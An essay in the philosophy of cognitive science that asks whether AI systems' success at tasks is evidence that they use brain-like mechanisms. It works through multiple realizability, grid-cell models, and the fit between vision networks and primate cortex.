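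The idea entered the philosophy of mind through Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that Putnam was attacking the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If the theory were true, some physical-chemical state would have to occur in all of them when, and only when, they were in pain. In 1967 Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences, claiming that the laws of psychology won't reduce to those of physics if each psychological kind corresponds to an open-ended list of physical ones. Fodor and Ned Block had already compared mental states to mousetraps, which we classify by what they do rather than what they contain.

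These arguments concern physical makeup, however, and many of them use an analogy with software. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of a "copy" command, which involves different physical processes on different hardware. Two computers running the same program still share an algorithm, so Putnam's original point is compatible with a brain and a machine sharing a mechanism at Marr's middle, algorithmic level. Guest and Martin need the stronger claim that different algorithms can do the same job. Putnam later argued for a claim close to this one, that creatures in different computational states could be in the same mental state.

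Several philosophers doubt that multiple realization is common. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that its defenders describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes one mental state seem to have many physical forms. Lawrence Shapiro points out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one remove corks in the same way. Mark Couch argues that the octopus eye and the primate eye, often cited as two mechanisms with one function, also differ in function, since they respond to different light and at different speeds. Shapiro and Thomas Polger conclude that strict multiple realization is "a relatively rare phenomenon".

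Their arguments barely support the inference from engineering success, though they seem to support the convergence camp. If two systems must match in fine detail to count as performing the same function, equal benchmark scores don't show that they do. A network and a person can both label 95% of a set of photographs correctly but differ in which ones they get wrong, how long they take and how many examples they needed.

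### Deep Blue and the lobster

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined roughly 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Decades earlier, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. They rely heavily on recognizing patterns. In de Groot's judgment, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Inferring from Deep Blue's victory that human champions win by searching millions of positions would have been a serious mistake.

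Deep Blue and Kasparov did share a mechanism at a coarse level, since both looked ahead, evaluated positions and chose a move. A defender of convergence can also say that they faced different tasks. Beating a champion while examining only 100 positions is harder than beating one without that limit, and Deep Blue could not have done it. I think this reply is correct, but it concedes a lot.

 Benchmarks rarely impose the brain's limits on time, energy or experience, so ordinary engineering success leaves room for methods that no brain could use.

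Biology offers a more detailed case. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a small circuit from the ganglion that controls a lobster's stomach. In the model, a pacemaker and two other cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The team varied the strengths of the seven connections between the cells and tried five or six versions of each cell, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. About 20% of them fired in the right order. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst. On all 15, 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the animals' range.

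Among the working circuits, six of the seven connections still had every strength tested, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. The seventh exceeded 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100, in only 0.1% of these circuits. It is also weak in real lobsters.

These figures show how much success can reveal at different levels of detail. Suppose that a particular lobster has one of the 20,250,000 combinations, and that an engineer picks a combination at random. The chance of a perfect match is 1 in 20,250,000. If the engineer's circuit then passes all 15 checks, the chance is about 45 times higher but still negligible, at 1 in 452,516. But half of the strengths tested for the seventh connection were 3 nanosiemens or less, so a random circuit has an even chance of correctly having a strength in that range, and a working circuit has a 99.9% chance.

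The simulation is limited evidence for multiple realizability. Its circuits are variants of one basic plan, so it shows that an architecture can succeed with different settings, but not that very different architectures would succeed. Prinz and colleagues add that further requirements, such as working properly under the chemicals that modulate the real circuit, might reduce the range of successful settings. The simulation also doesn't show which settings animals have. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examines the conclusion that real circuits vary widely.

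### From fallacy to evidence

The obvious reply to Guest and Martin is that scientists rarely prove anything by deduction. They count a theory as supported when a result it predicts occurs. This reasoning commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but science could hardly do without it. Guest and Martin already say that they don't advocate deductive rules for inductive problems, and they note that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy.

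The conditional they defend guarantees that a match provides some support. If a shared mechanism always produces a match, a match raises confidence in a shared mechanism whenever the question was open and *b*, the probability of a match without a shared mechanism, is below 1. But the increase may be tiny. Starting from 0.2, confidence rises to 0.83 if *b* is 0.05 and only to 0.21 if *b* is 0.95.

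Guest and Martin answer that switching to probabilities doesn't fix an argument whose premises are false, and that abduction works only if there are some good explanations to choose from. They take from the philosopher John Norton the idea that an induction is justified by facts about its subject, not by the form of the argument. Someone who measures the melting point of one sample of a chemical element can generalize to other samples because the element is uniform. The same inference fails for wax, which can be a mixture of substances.

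Norton's idea also explains why some of the inferences that Guest and Martin formalize are better than others. They give the inference from monkey brains to human brains the same logical form as the inference from networks to brains. But monkeys and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, which is an independent reason to expect similar mechanisms, and networks don't share that ancestry. The contravariance principle would give a different reason to expect networks to share mechanisms with brains if it were true at the relevant level of detail, so the two camps disagree more about facts than about logic.

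Under this restatement, the claim that success is no evidence about mechanism fails, because it would require a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the possibility of other mechanisms shows only that *b* is above zero. But anyone who infers a shared mechanism from success still has to explain why systems with other mechanisms would probably have failed, and the explanation has to fit the level of detail at which they claim the mechanism is shared. Deep Blue makes that very hard to do for chess.

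### Severe tests

Some critics prefer a standard that doesn't require guessing *b* for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, argue that researchers often make strong claims about similarities between networks and humans without testing them severely. They take this idea of testing from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) gives its minimum requirement, which is that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of revealing the claim's flaws.

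A network's high score on ordinary photographs fails this requirement as evidence that it recognizes objects the way people do, because a network using quite different features could score just as well. A better test changes something that should matter if the claim is true. For example, when researchers rearrange the parts of an object, people tend to put it in a different category, while the networks Mayo describes do not. She adds that adjusting a network until its answers match people's doesn't restore the claim that both rely on the same features.

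A severe test usually has a high likelihood ratio, but the severity and Bayesian standards can lead to different conclusions. The Bayesian calculation includes the claim's prior probability, so a claim that was very improbable beforehand can still be probably false after passing a test that few false claims would pass. Severity concerns how well the test probed the claim, regardless of its prior probability, so a severe tester can say that the claim passed a demanding test without saying how probable it is.

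The standards also require different comparisons. If model A predicts brain recordings far better than model B, the data may favor A by an enormous ratio. This doesn't meet Mayo's requirement, because the comparison would not have exposed a difference between A's mechanism and the brain's. A careful Bayesian would agree that B is the wrong comparison, because the relevant alternative is every other mechanism that could have produced the same predictions, but no one can list them all. Severe testers try to make *b* low by designing an experiment that systems with other mechanisms would probably fail.

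Selective reporting can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a network has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests if its mechanism differs from the brain's. The chance that it passes at least one is 64%, so a paper that reports a single pass and omits the failures is weak evidence. Bowers and colleagues think that peer review encourages this selection, because reviewers ask for "solutions", meaning models that resemble humans, and turn down demonstrations that a model fails. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers reports that leading AI conferences rejected a toolkit for running psychological experiments on vision models three times. He sees some progress, such as a recent competition that invited researchers to build tests that make models fail.

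Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, object to a related article by Bowers and colleagues. They argue that an incomplete science will have imperfect models, and that it would be a mistake to abandon networks that can recognize objects for toy models that do well on a checklist. This is a good reason to keep working with the networks, but a model can be the best available even when we lack good evidence that it shares the brain's mechanism.

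### Winning on the available hardware

Engineers favor architectures that run fast on the chips they have, and those chips are not much like brains. This is a more specific reason to think that AI often succeeds with mechanisms unlike the brain's. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

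Her main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight. Wide acceptance took about two more decades, largely because ordinary processors are slow at the matrix multiplications these networks require. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and animation, do them quickly. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

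Better chips helped convolutional networks succeed after 2012 without making them more like the visual cortex. Larger collections of labeled images also helped, but they too were a change in the engineers' circumstances. Someone who judged theories of vision by engineering success would have counted the architecture's poor record against it in 1995 and its later success in its favor.

The same consideration weakens the evidence from failed rivals. Capsule networks, which were designed to represent the spatial relations among parts better than convolutional networks do, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that brains use nothing similar. The failures of symbolic AI are harder to blame on its tools, since Hooker notes that the dominant programming languages suited it well for decades.

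*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that practical choices have moved artificial networks away from biology. In the 1980s researchers could train networks with the Boltzmann machine algorithm, which adjusts each connection using only local information, as biological learning seems to do. They mostly chose backpropagation, which needs information from the whole network but trains much more efficiently. Networks whose units fire in spikes, as neurons do, never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

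Transformers are the clearest recent case. Fishman and Hancox-Li write that the move to them had "no biological inspiration at all". Recurrent neural networks, which copy the feedback found throughout cortex, were the standard architecture for language until transformers replaced them. In an online note about neuroscience and AI, Keith Murray takes this history as evidence that resembling the brain is not what makes an algorithm succeed in AI. Murray also rejects the argument that because brains use efficient algorithms, an efficient algorithm must be one that brains use. The transformer is a powerful algorithm, but nobody has firmly established that brains implement it.

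Efficiency also depends on the hardware. A recurrent network has to process a 1,000-word text in 1,000 successive steps, because each step depends on the result of the one before. During training, a transformer can process all 1,000 positions at once, which makes fuller use of a GPU. A person who hears the words one at a time would not benefit from this. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the advantage may reinforce itself, as chipmakers optimize for transformers and researchers then neglect alternatives that lack efficient hardware.

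Still, GPUs, like brains, are massively parallel. Hooker reports that essays from the 1980s cited biological evidence to argue that neural networks would need such parallelism. The hardware argument is therefore weak against the claim that brains and networks both spread their work across many simple units, but much stronger against the claim that brains process language the way transformers do.

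Even when one architecture clearly outperforms another, its basic plan may have little to do with the result. Transformers overtook convolutional networks on many image tasks, but Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work in which convolutional networks became competitive again after engineers gave them some of the design improvements used in transformers. The success of an architecture that runs badly on GPUs would be more informative, because a good fit with the hardware could not explain it.

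## The view that success shows what is possible and why

Even when an architecture outperforms others because it suits the available chips, its success disproves the claim that a system of that kind could never do the task. A stronger version of this view holds that networks can also explain why brains have some of their features, by showing that training for a task produces those features.

### Refuting claims of impossibility

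Many theories of the mind include claims of the form "no system can do Y without X". A single system that does Y without X refutes such a claim. This argument is deductively valid, unlike the inference from success to a shared mechanism, and it works no matter how little the system resembles a brain. Deep Blue, for example, refuted the claim that a chess champion must consider only a few well-chosen continuations.

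In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara compare AI systems used to show what is possible to what the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls minimal models. A minimal model need not resemble anything real, but researchers can still learn from it because it can give them good reason to be less confident that one thing is necessary for another.

Grüne-Yanoff's example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighborhoods. Schelling placed two types of agents on a grid. An agent stays if some minimum share of its neighbors, say one-third, are of its own type, and otherwise it moves. At one-third, an agent with eight neighbors stays even if five are of the other type. When an agent leaves, its old neighbors of the same type have one fewer similar neighbor, which may put them below the minimum and make them move too. These chain reactions can end with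 the two types living largely apart, even though no agent's rule requires it.

Schelling's model undermined the belief that segregation *must* come from strong racist preferences or systemic discrimination. It doesn't show how any real city became segregated, and Schelling didn't try to show that his grid resembled one. Real segregation could still be entirely the result of racism.

We can learn this kind of lesson from a minimal model only if informed people find its scenario a believable way the world could be. A working AI system has an advantage because nobody has to guess whether it could do the task, but it may have done the task under the wrong conditions. For example, a language model that trains on thousands of times more words than a child hears can't by itself refute the claim that children need innate knowledge of grammar because they hear so little.

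### From how-possibly to how-actually

A how-possibly explanation becomes a how-actually explanation when it identifies the mechanism that really produces the phenomenon. Suzuki and Sugawara treat the two as ends of a continuous scale. Accurate prediction alone does not make a model a how-actually explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well by adding circles to circles, but it did not explain what makes planets move.

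For the far end of the scale, Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements from Cao and Yamins:

- **Predictively adequate runnable abstraction:** the model takes the same type of input as the brain, performs the relevant task, and broadly predicts how people or animals behave when they do it.
- **Transform similarity:** the model's internal activity lines up with the brain's under the same kind of mapping that lines up one individual's brain with another's.

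Engineering success meets only part of the first requirement, because it doesn't show that the machine behaves as people do. Suzuki and Sugawara think that convolutional networks meet both requirements as models of the ventral stream, but that language models do not yet meet them for human language. Part of the problem is that nobody knows the brain's stages of language processing well enough to say what a successful match would look like.

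### Using networks to ask why

In 2023 Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argued that neural networks can help answer "why" questions about minds and brains. One way to explain a feature of the brain is to show that it is a good solution to a problem the animal faces. Researchers can train a network on that problem and see whether the feature appears. The inference needs five premises:

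1. Brains have property F.
2. Networks trained for task T usually develop F.
3. Similar networks that did not train for T usually lack F.
4. Nobody built F into the network's design or its training targets.
5. Brains evolved or learned to do T.

If all five are true, brains probably have F because they do T. The argument doesn't require the network and the brain to share a whole mechanism. It also doesn't require the full contravariance principle, because it concerns one property at a time.

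The third premise calls for two controls, training the same network on other tasks and examining it before any training. If 90% of networks trained for T develop F, but so do 85% of networks trained for something else, T explains almost nothing about F. Researchers have found units that resemble place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, in networks trained only to recognize objects and even in untrained networks with random weights. Anyone who found such units in a navigation network and skipped the controls would wrongly attribute them to navigation training.

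Researchers have to check the second and fourth premises differently, by varying the design choices that have nothing to do with T and seeing whether F persists.

### Grid cells and path integration

Grid cells are a good test of the "why" argument because they have a striking property to explain. They are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, and each one fires at many places as an animal moves around. These places form a regular triangular lattice across the space the animal explores. Researchers call the pattern hexagonal because each firing location has six equally distant nearest neighbors.

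Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. The lattices of successive modules differ in spacing by a factor of roughly 1.4.

The leading explanation is path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why a repeating code suits this task. A corridor with 12 positions needs 12 place cells if each cell marks one position. Seven cells are enough if they form two modules, one of three cells that fire in turn and repeat every three steps, and another of four cells that repeat every four steps, because each position then has its own pair of active cells. This code is also easy to update, because a step forward moves the activity on by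 one cell in each module, wherever the animal is.

Two papers from 2018 seemed to show that training for path integration produces grid cells. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to convert a series of movements into coordinates, and found units that fired in grids and bands, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in one layer of a large reinforcement-learning system. They had trained that layer with heavy dropout, which randomly silences units. Critics later argued that the layer's patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

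Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained clearer hexagonal grids in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Their networks also learned path integration, but the units could not have negative activity and the target outputs had a special shape. The researchers used the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why hexagons appeared.

### Eleven thousand networks

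In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network is to develop grid cells when trained on path integration. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks in a simulated square arena with sides of 2.2 meters. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities, and had to output its current position. The team varied the architecture, the activation function, the training algorithm and how the output represented position, among other things.

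They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 centimeters. Their standard for grid cells was lenient, since one unit with a high enough "grid score" qualified the whole network. They also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have favored the original claim. Even so, few networks developed any grid-like units, though most learned path integration.

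These results are a problem for any inference about minds from engineering success, because networks solved path integration both with and without grid cells. Success at the task therefore could not show which kind of code a brain would use.

The choice of output mattered most. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grid cells in networks that had to output coordinates, the format that Cueva and Wei had used. They also found none when each output unit had a simple bump of activity around a preferred location. Grid-like units appeared only when a ring of suppression surrounded the bump. A standard formula for such a target is

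target = α₁ exp(−*d*²/2σ₁²) − α₂ exp(−*d*²/2σ₂²),

where *d* is the distance from the unit's preferred location, α₁ and σ₁ are the height and width of the central bump, and α₂ and σ₂ are those of the wider surround.

The ring gives the targets a preferred spacing. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. A plain bump contains mostly long waves and has no preferred spacing. Subtracting a surround of the right strength cancels the longest waves and leaves a band around one wavelength. A network that learns to reproduce the targets then relies on waves of about that length. Two sets of waves at right angles make a square lattice, and three sets at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal one.

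Ruling out negative activity favors three sets of waves over two. If each wave ranges from −1 to 1 and their peaks coincide, two sets add up to values between −2 and 2, while three add up to values between −1.5 and 3. The hexagonal pattern made by three sets therefore needs a smaller constant added to keep it from going negative.

So the lattice came largely from the researchers' choice of target. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the bump determined the spacing of the grid. Almost every network that developed a grid had only one module, whereas brains have several.

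The result was also fragile. Several papers described their targets with a formula like the one above, in which the bump and the surround have equal heights, but their code used a slightly different function, in which the two largely cancel. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the published formula, the grids disappeared. They then varied the two heights within the range where theory allows lattices. Out of 1,086 networks, only one scored better than those trained with the function in the code, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random seeds scored poorly.

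Real place cells are less uniform than any of these targets. Their firing areas vary in size, and many cells fire in several places. When the team gave the output units the same kind of variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

The second and fourth premises of the "why" argument both fail for these networks. Most networks that learned the task did not develop the property, and in those that did, their training targets helped produce it. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that such models would have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists had not already discovered them.

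In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues reported that some of these networks predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues wondered how networks with so few grid cells could do this. They suggest that when a network's activity varies in more independent ways, the fitted linear map has more signals to combine. Such networks did predict the activity better, but they warn that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

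### The defenders' reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, including Nayebi and Yamins, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the sweep of thousands of settings was entirely consistent with their theory. They argued that hexagonal grids robustly appear where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere. If so, the high failure rate is no objection, because the theory never predicted that most of those settings would work.

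This reply is somewhat persuasive. The share of networks that develop grid cells depends on which networks researchers train, and the brain is not a random draw from a list of settings. If real neurons meet the theory's conditions, it doesn't matter how many artificial networks violate them.

But the critics did not accept that the theory predicts its own successes so well. In the 2022 sweep, most networks within the theory's allowed range had failed too. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) repeated that trained networks almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the networks.

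Even if the defenders are right about when grids appear, their reply changes the claim. The 2018 papers suggested that path integration produces grid cells, whereas the defenders claim that it does so when combined with nonnegative activity and targets of a particular shape. Explaining real grid cells this way would require evidence that the brain has something like those targets. Dorrell and Whittington say that real place cells fit a plain bump better than one with a suppressive ring, and that there is no evidence yet for the link the theory needs.

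### What path integration does explain

The most informative control removes path integration and keeps everything else. Dorrell and Whittington review models that do this. These models compute an efficient nonnegative code for targets with suppressive rings, without any movement. They still produce hexagonal grids, so path integration does not explain why those grids are hexagonal.

Path integration does explain why the lattices in a real module share an orientation. Without it, the model cells fall into two groups whose lattices differ in orientation by 30 degrees, which nobody has observed in animals. Adding path integration lines the lattices up. The "why" argument works here because the alignment depends on the task.

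Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, derived grid cells without using place-cell targets at all. They required every movement Δ*x* to have a fixed matrix *T* that updates the code *g* correctly from any position *x*:

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *T*(Δ*x*)*g*(*x*).

This restricts the code to sums of a limited number of waves. Each wave needs two dimensions of activity, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so a population of *N* cells can carry fewer than *N*/2 waves. But unless a large constant is added, a cell needs several waves to keep its activity from going negative. There are too few waves for every cell to have its own set, so the cells share the same waves and shift them by different amounts. Their firing maps are therefore shifted copies of one lattice, the defining feature of a module.

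The hexagonal shape arises because the code must distinguish positions well. Very long waves barely change within the area an animal visits, and very short ones are wasted on separating points that are almost next to each other. A hexagonal lattice fits the most waves into the useful range between them. Dorrell and colleagues chose the length scales that define this range, so the spacing is partly an input to their theory, but they did not build in a lattice.

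In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington compare what happens with and without path integration under two kinds of objective. A linear objective keeps rewarding the code for pushing positions further apart, even if they are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear one stops once two positions are distinct enough, which leaves more capacity for the confusable pairs. When cells are scarce, the best codes are:

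| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells with one firing area | Cells with many scattered firing areas |
| With path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are more cells than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Path integration therefore explains grid cells only in combination with a shortage of neurons, nonnegative activity and a demand for precise coding. Dorrell and Whittington think the field has largely settled on an explanation of this kind. They also report that Schaeffer and colleagues later trained networks with the nonlinear objective and no place-cell targets, and that these networks developed several modules.

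I consider this a qualified success for the "why" argument, but most of the explanation came from theory and controlled comparisons. Researchers argued for about a decade before they found out which design choices produced which properties.

### What remains open

A network can share a property with the brain but produce it by a different mechanism. The brain has "conjunctive" cells, which respond to both the animal's position and the direction it is facing. In the leading mechanistic models, these cells push activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves, and measured connections between neurons match that arrangement. In standard recurrent networks, according to Dorrell and Whittington, units that fire in parallel bands seem to do the path integration instead, and the networks can track position without their grid cells. These networks are a how-possibly explanation of path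 integration, but the evidence suggests that in this respect they are not a how-actually one.

The fifth premise, that the brain's grid system evolved or learned to do this task, is less secure than it seemed. Peer reviewers, whose comments eLife published with Dorrell and Whittington's article, objected that it overstated the experimental evidence. Path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and grid patterns are weaker in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals still keep track of their position to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, though they still think the evidence as a whole favors path integration.

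One reviewer also warned against using a single model both to discover what grid cells are for and to find the settings that produce them, since researchers can adjust the settings until grid cells appear. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory with narrow settings just holds only for those settings, and that they never found the 2022 sweep as damning as the researchers who ran it did. Their reply is a fair defense of a model that makes good predictions, but a weaker defense of using a network to infer what a brain area is for, unless there is independent evidence that the brain has those settings.

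*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the task determines the organization of the population more directly than it determines the behavior of single cells. If an animal walks one lattice spacing along one direction of the grid, its module of grid cells returns to its starting pattern of activity. The same happens along a second direction, so the possible patterns form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Recordings from real grid cells show this shape. The paper argues mathematically that path integration requires it, given assumptions such as bounded firing rates.

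But when Xu and colleagues built a network with a torus already in place, its units had hexagonal firing maps only if the torus was intermediate in size. With a small torus the maps were diffuse, and with a large one they looked more like squares. The researchers leave open what selects the hexagonal pattern in the brain.

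## Convolutional networks and primate vision

The evidence from grid cells comes from a fairly simple task and a small modeling literature. Object recognition is a harder task, and researchers have compared far more networks with far more recordings. If hard tasks force similar solutions, networks should become more like the primate visual system as they get better at recognizing objects, and for several years they did.

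### From Hubel and Wiesel to AlexNet

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and described two kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell also responds to a particular angle, but it keeps responding when the edge shifts slightly. To explain the difference, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell takes input from several simple cells tuned to the same angle at neighboring places, so it responds if any of them does.

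Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 turned this diagram into a working network. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes it as implementing and extending Hubel and Wiesel's theory. The network alternates layers of feature detectors with layers that pool over nearby positions, so that later cells respond to larger patterns wherever they appear. Convolutional networks kept this design but learned their filters by backpropagation. AlexNet was a much larger convolutional network trained on GPUs.

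Convolutional networks were designed with a hierarchy, local filters and pooling, but the edge detectors in AlexNet's first layer, which resemble simple cells, emerged in training.

Fukushima gave all detectors of one type identical connections, whatever part of the image they covered. This part of the design came from neither neurons nor training. A machine therefore doesn't have to learn the same feature separately for each part of the image, but neurons in different parts of the cortex have no known way to copy one another's connections.

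### Accuracy and brain fit in 2014

Before Yamins and colleagues built the network that predicted nearly half of the explainable variance in IT cortex, they searched through thousands of smaller ones. Each had 57 settings, including the number of layers (one to three), the thresholds and the area each unit pooled over. The filter weights were drawn at random from ranges that the settings specified, so the search compared architectures rather than learned features.

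For each network, the team measured how well a simple classifier could sort objects using the network's outputs, and how well those outputs predicted the IT recordings. The correlation between these two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with random settings and 0.78 among 2,043 networks that an automatic search had selected for accuracy. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well networks predicted the recordings in the first group and about 61% in the second (the squares of the correlations). No single setting predicted this nearly as well as accuracy did.

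The team also selected 1,876 networks directly for how well they predicted IT. The best networks from the accuracy search predicted IT just as well, even though that search used no neural data. This is good evidence that the task favors brain-like settings, but the search tested only convolutional networks.

The final network had four layers. Yamins and colleagues optimized it on images of other kinds of objects against other backgrounds, then tested it on the images the monkeys had seen. It recognized objects about as well as a classifier that used the IT recordings, even when the objects varied widely in position, size and pose. The comparison models included raw pixels, a standard set of computer-vision features, models of the early visual areas V1 and V2, and HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream that also follows the simple-and-complex scheme. All of them did reasonably well when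 the objects varied little but fell far behind when the variation was large. HMAX predicted IT no better than the V2-like model did, so the simple-and-complex scheme was not enough by itself.

The order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas. Each successive layer predicted IT better, while the next-to-last layer best predicted V4, explaining 51.7% of its explainable variance, against 34.1% for the best comparison model. No one had trained the network's middle layers to resemble any brain area. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) reports the same pattern in another convolutional network, with earlier layers fitting V4 better and later ones fitting IT better.

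The match between the order of network layers and the order of visual areas is less firm than it first appeared. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. For most tasks, the layer that best predicted V1 came before the layer that best predicted V4. But the same layer best predicted both areas in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, and in an untrained network. Since the architecture doesn't guarantee the match, finding one gives some information about the task.

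But the brain data may not require a hierarchy. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained two networks directly on human brain scans of V1 to V4, one with a single chain of layers for all four areas and one with a separate branch for each. The branching network predicted the scans accurately without arranging the areas in a hierarchy. Bowers and colleagues also cite a scanning study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that used a more powerful design than earlier studies and did not find the match between later layers and later areas.

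### When accuracy stopped helping

Yamins and colleagues' correlation suggested that models of the brain would improve as engineers built better classifiers. Researchers could follow the results on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes it as a composite of tests that compare networks with neural responses and with people's behavior. Brain-Score's tests of IT include one that uses the same kind of recordings as the 2014 experiment.

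In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) plotted Brain-Score's IT results against accuracy on ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used in AlexNet's contest. Fit to IT rose with accuracy only until networks labeled about 70% of the photographs correctly, where the best explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that level, more accurate networks fitted IT less well.

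Anyone can submit a model to a leaderboard, and the details of its training may be unknown. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a standard public library and a different set of IT recordings, made while monkeys looked at various points in natural images. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and has human scores. Of these networks, 111 (30%) performed within the human range and four exceeded it. Brain fit again rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, fit the IT recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

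The third comparison concerned which parts of an image people and networks use to recognize an object. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a picture that help a computer recognize the object. The maps that different players produce agree closely. Researchers can compute a similar map for a network by measuring how much a small change to each pixel would alter its decision. A network trained to resist images designed to fool it matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. The match fell steeply among networks more accurate than that one.

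In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) report that people recognized a hare almost entirely by its head, while a vision transformer also relied on the grass behind it. Relying on the grass is a sensible strategy for scoring well on photographs from the internet, where hares often sit on grass, but it would be a poor one for an animal that had to find a hare somewhere else.

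### A fall or a plateau?

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a fall. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images, which ranged from one per category to the full dataset. Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, so this design gives a clearer view of what each factor does. They summarized the results in two curves:

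neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^−0.16,

behavioral fit = 1 − 1.4*C*^−0.06.

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 is the highest possible score. Neural fit is an average across visual areas, and behavioral fit measures whether networks and primates confuse the same objects. As computing power increases, the neural curve approaches 0.48 without passing it, while the behavioral curve keeps rising toward 1. Halving the behavioral curve's remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing power, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that both curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

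The newest evidence also favors a plateau. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that brain fit leveled off in all eight of their datasets, which covered electrode recordings from macaques and three kinds of human brain recording. They fitted the curves to the controlled set of networks, but the curves also described ready-made networks left out of the fitting, including some trained on internet-scale data.

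Two differences in method help explain the disagreement. The formula that Gokce and Schrimpf used can only rise toward a ceiling, so a modest decline among the most accurate networks would look like scatter around a flat line. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so a few unusually good networks near 70% could make the later decline look steeper. The plateau has broader support because it appears in eight datasets and in networks that differ in controlled ways. The decline may be real for particular recordings from IT.

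Either result undermines a simple inference from performance to mechanism. An increase in ImageNet accuracy from 30% to 60% is a reason to expect a better match to IT, but an increase from 75% to 90% is not.

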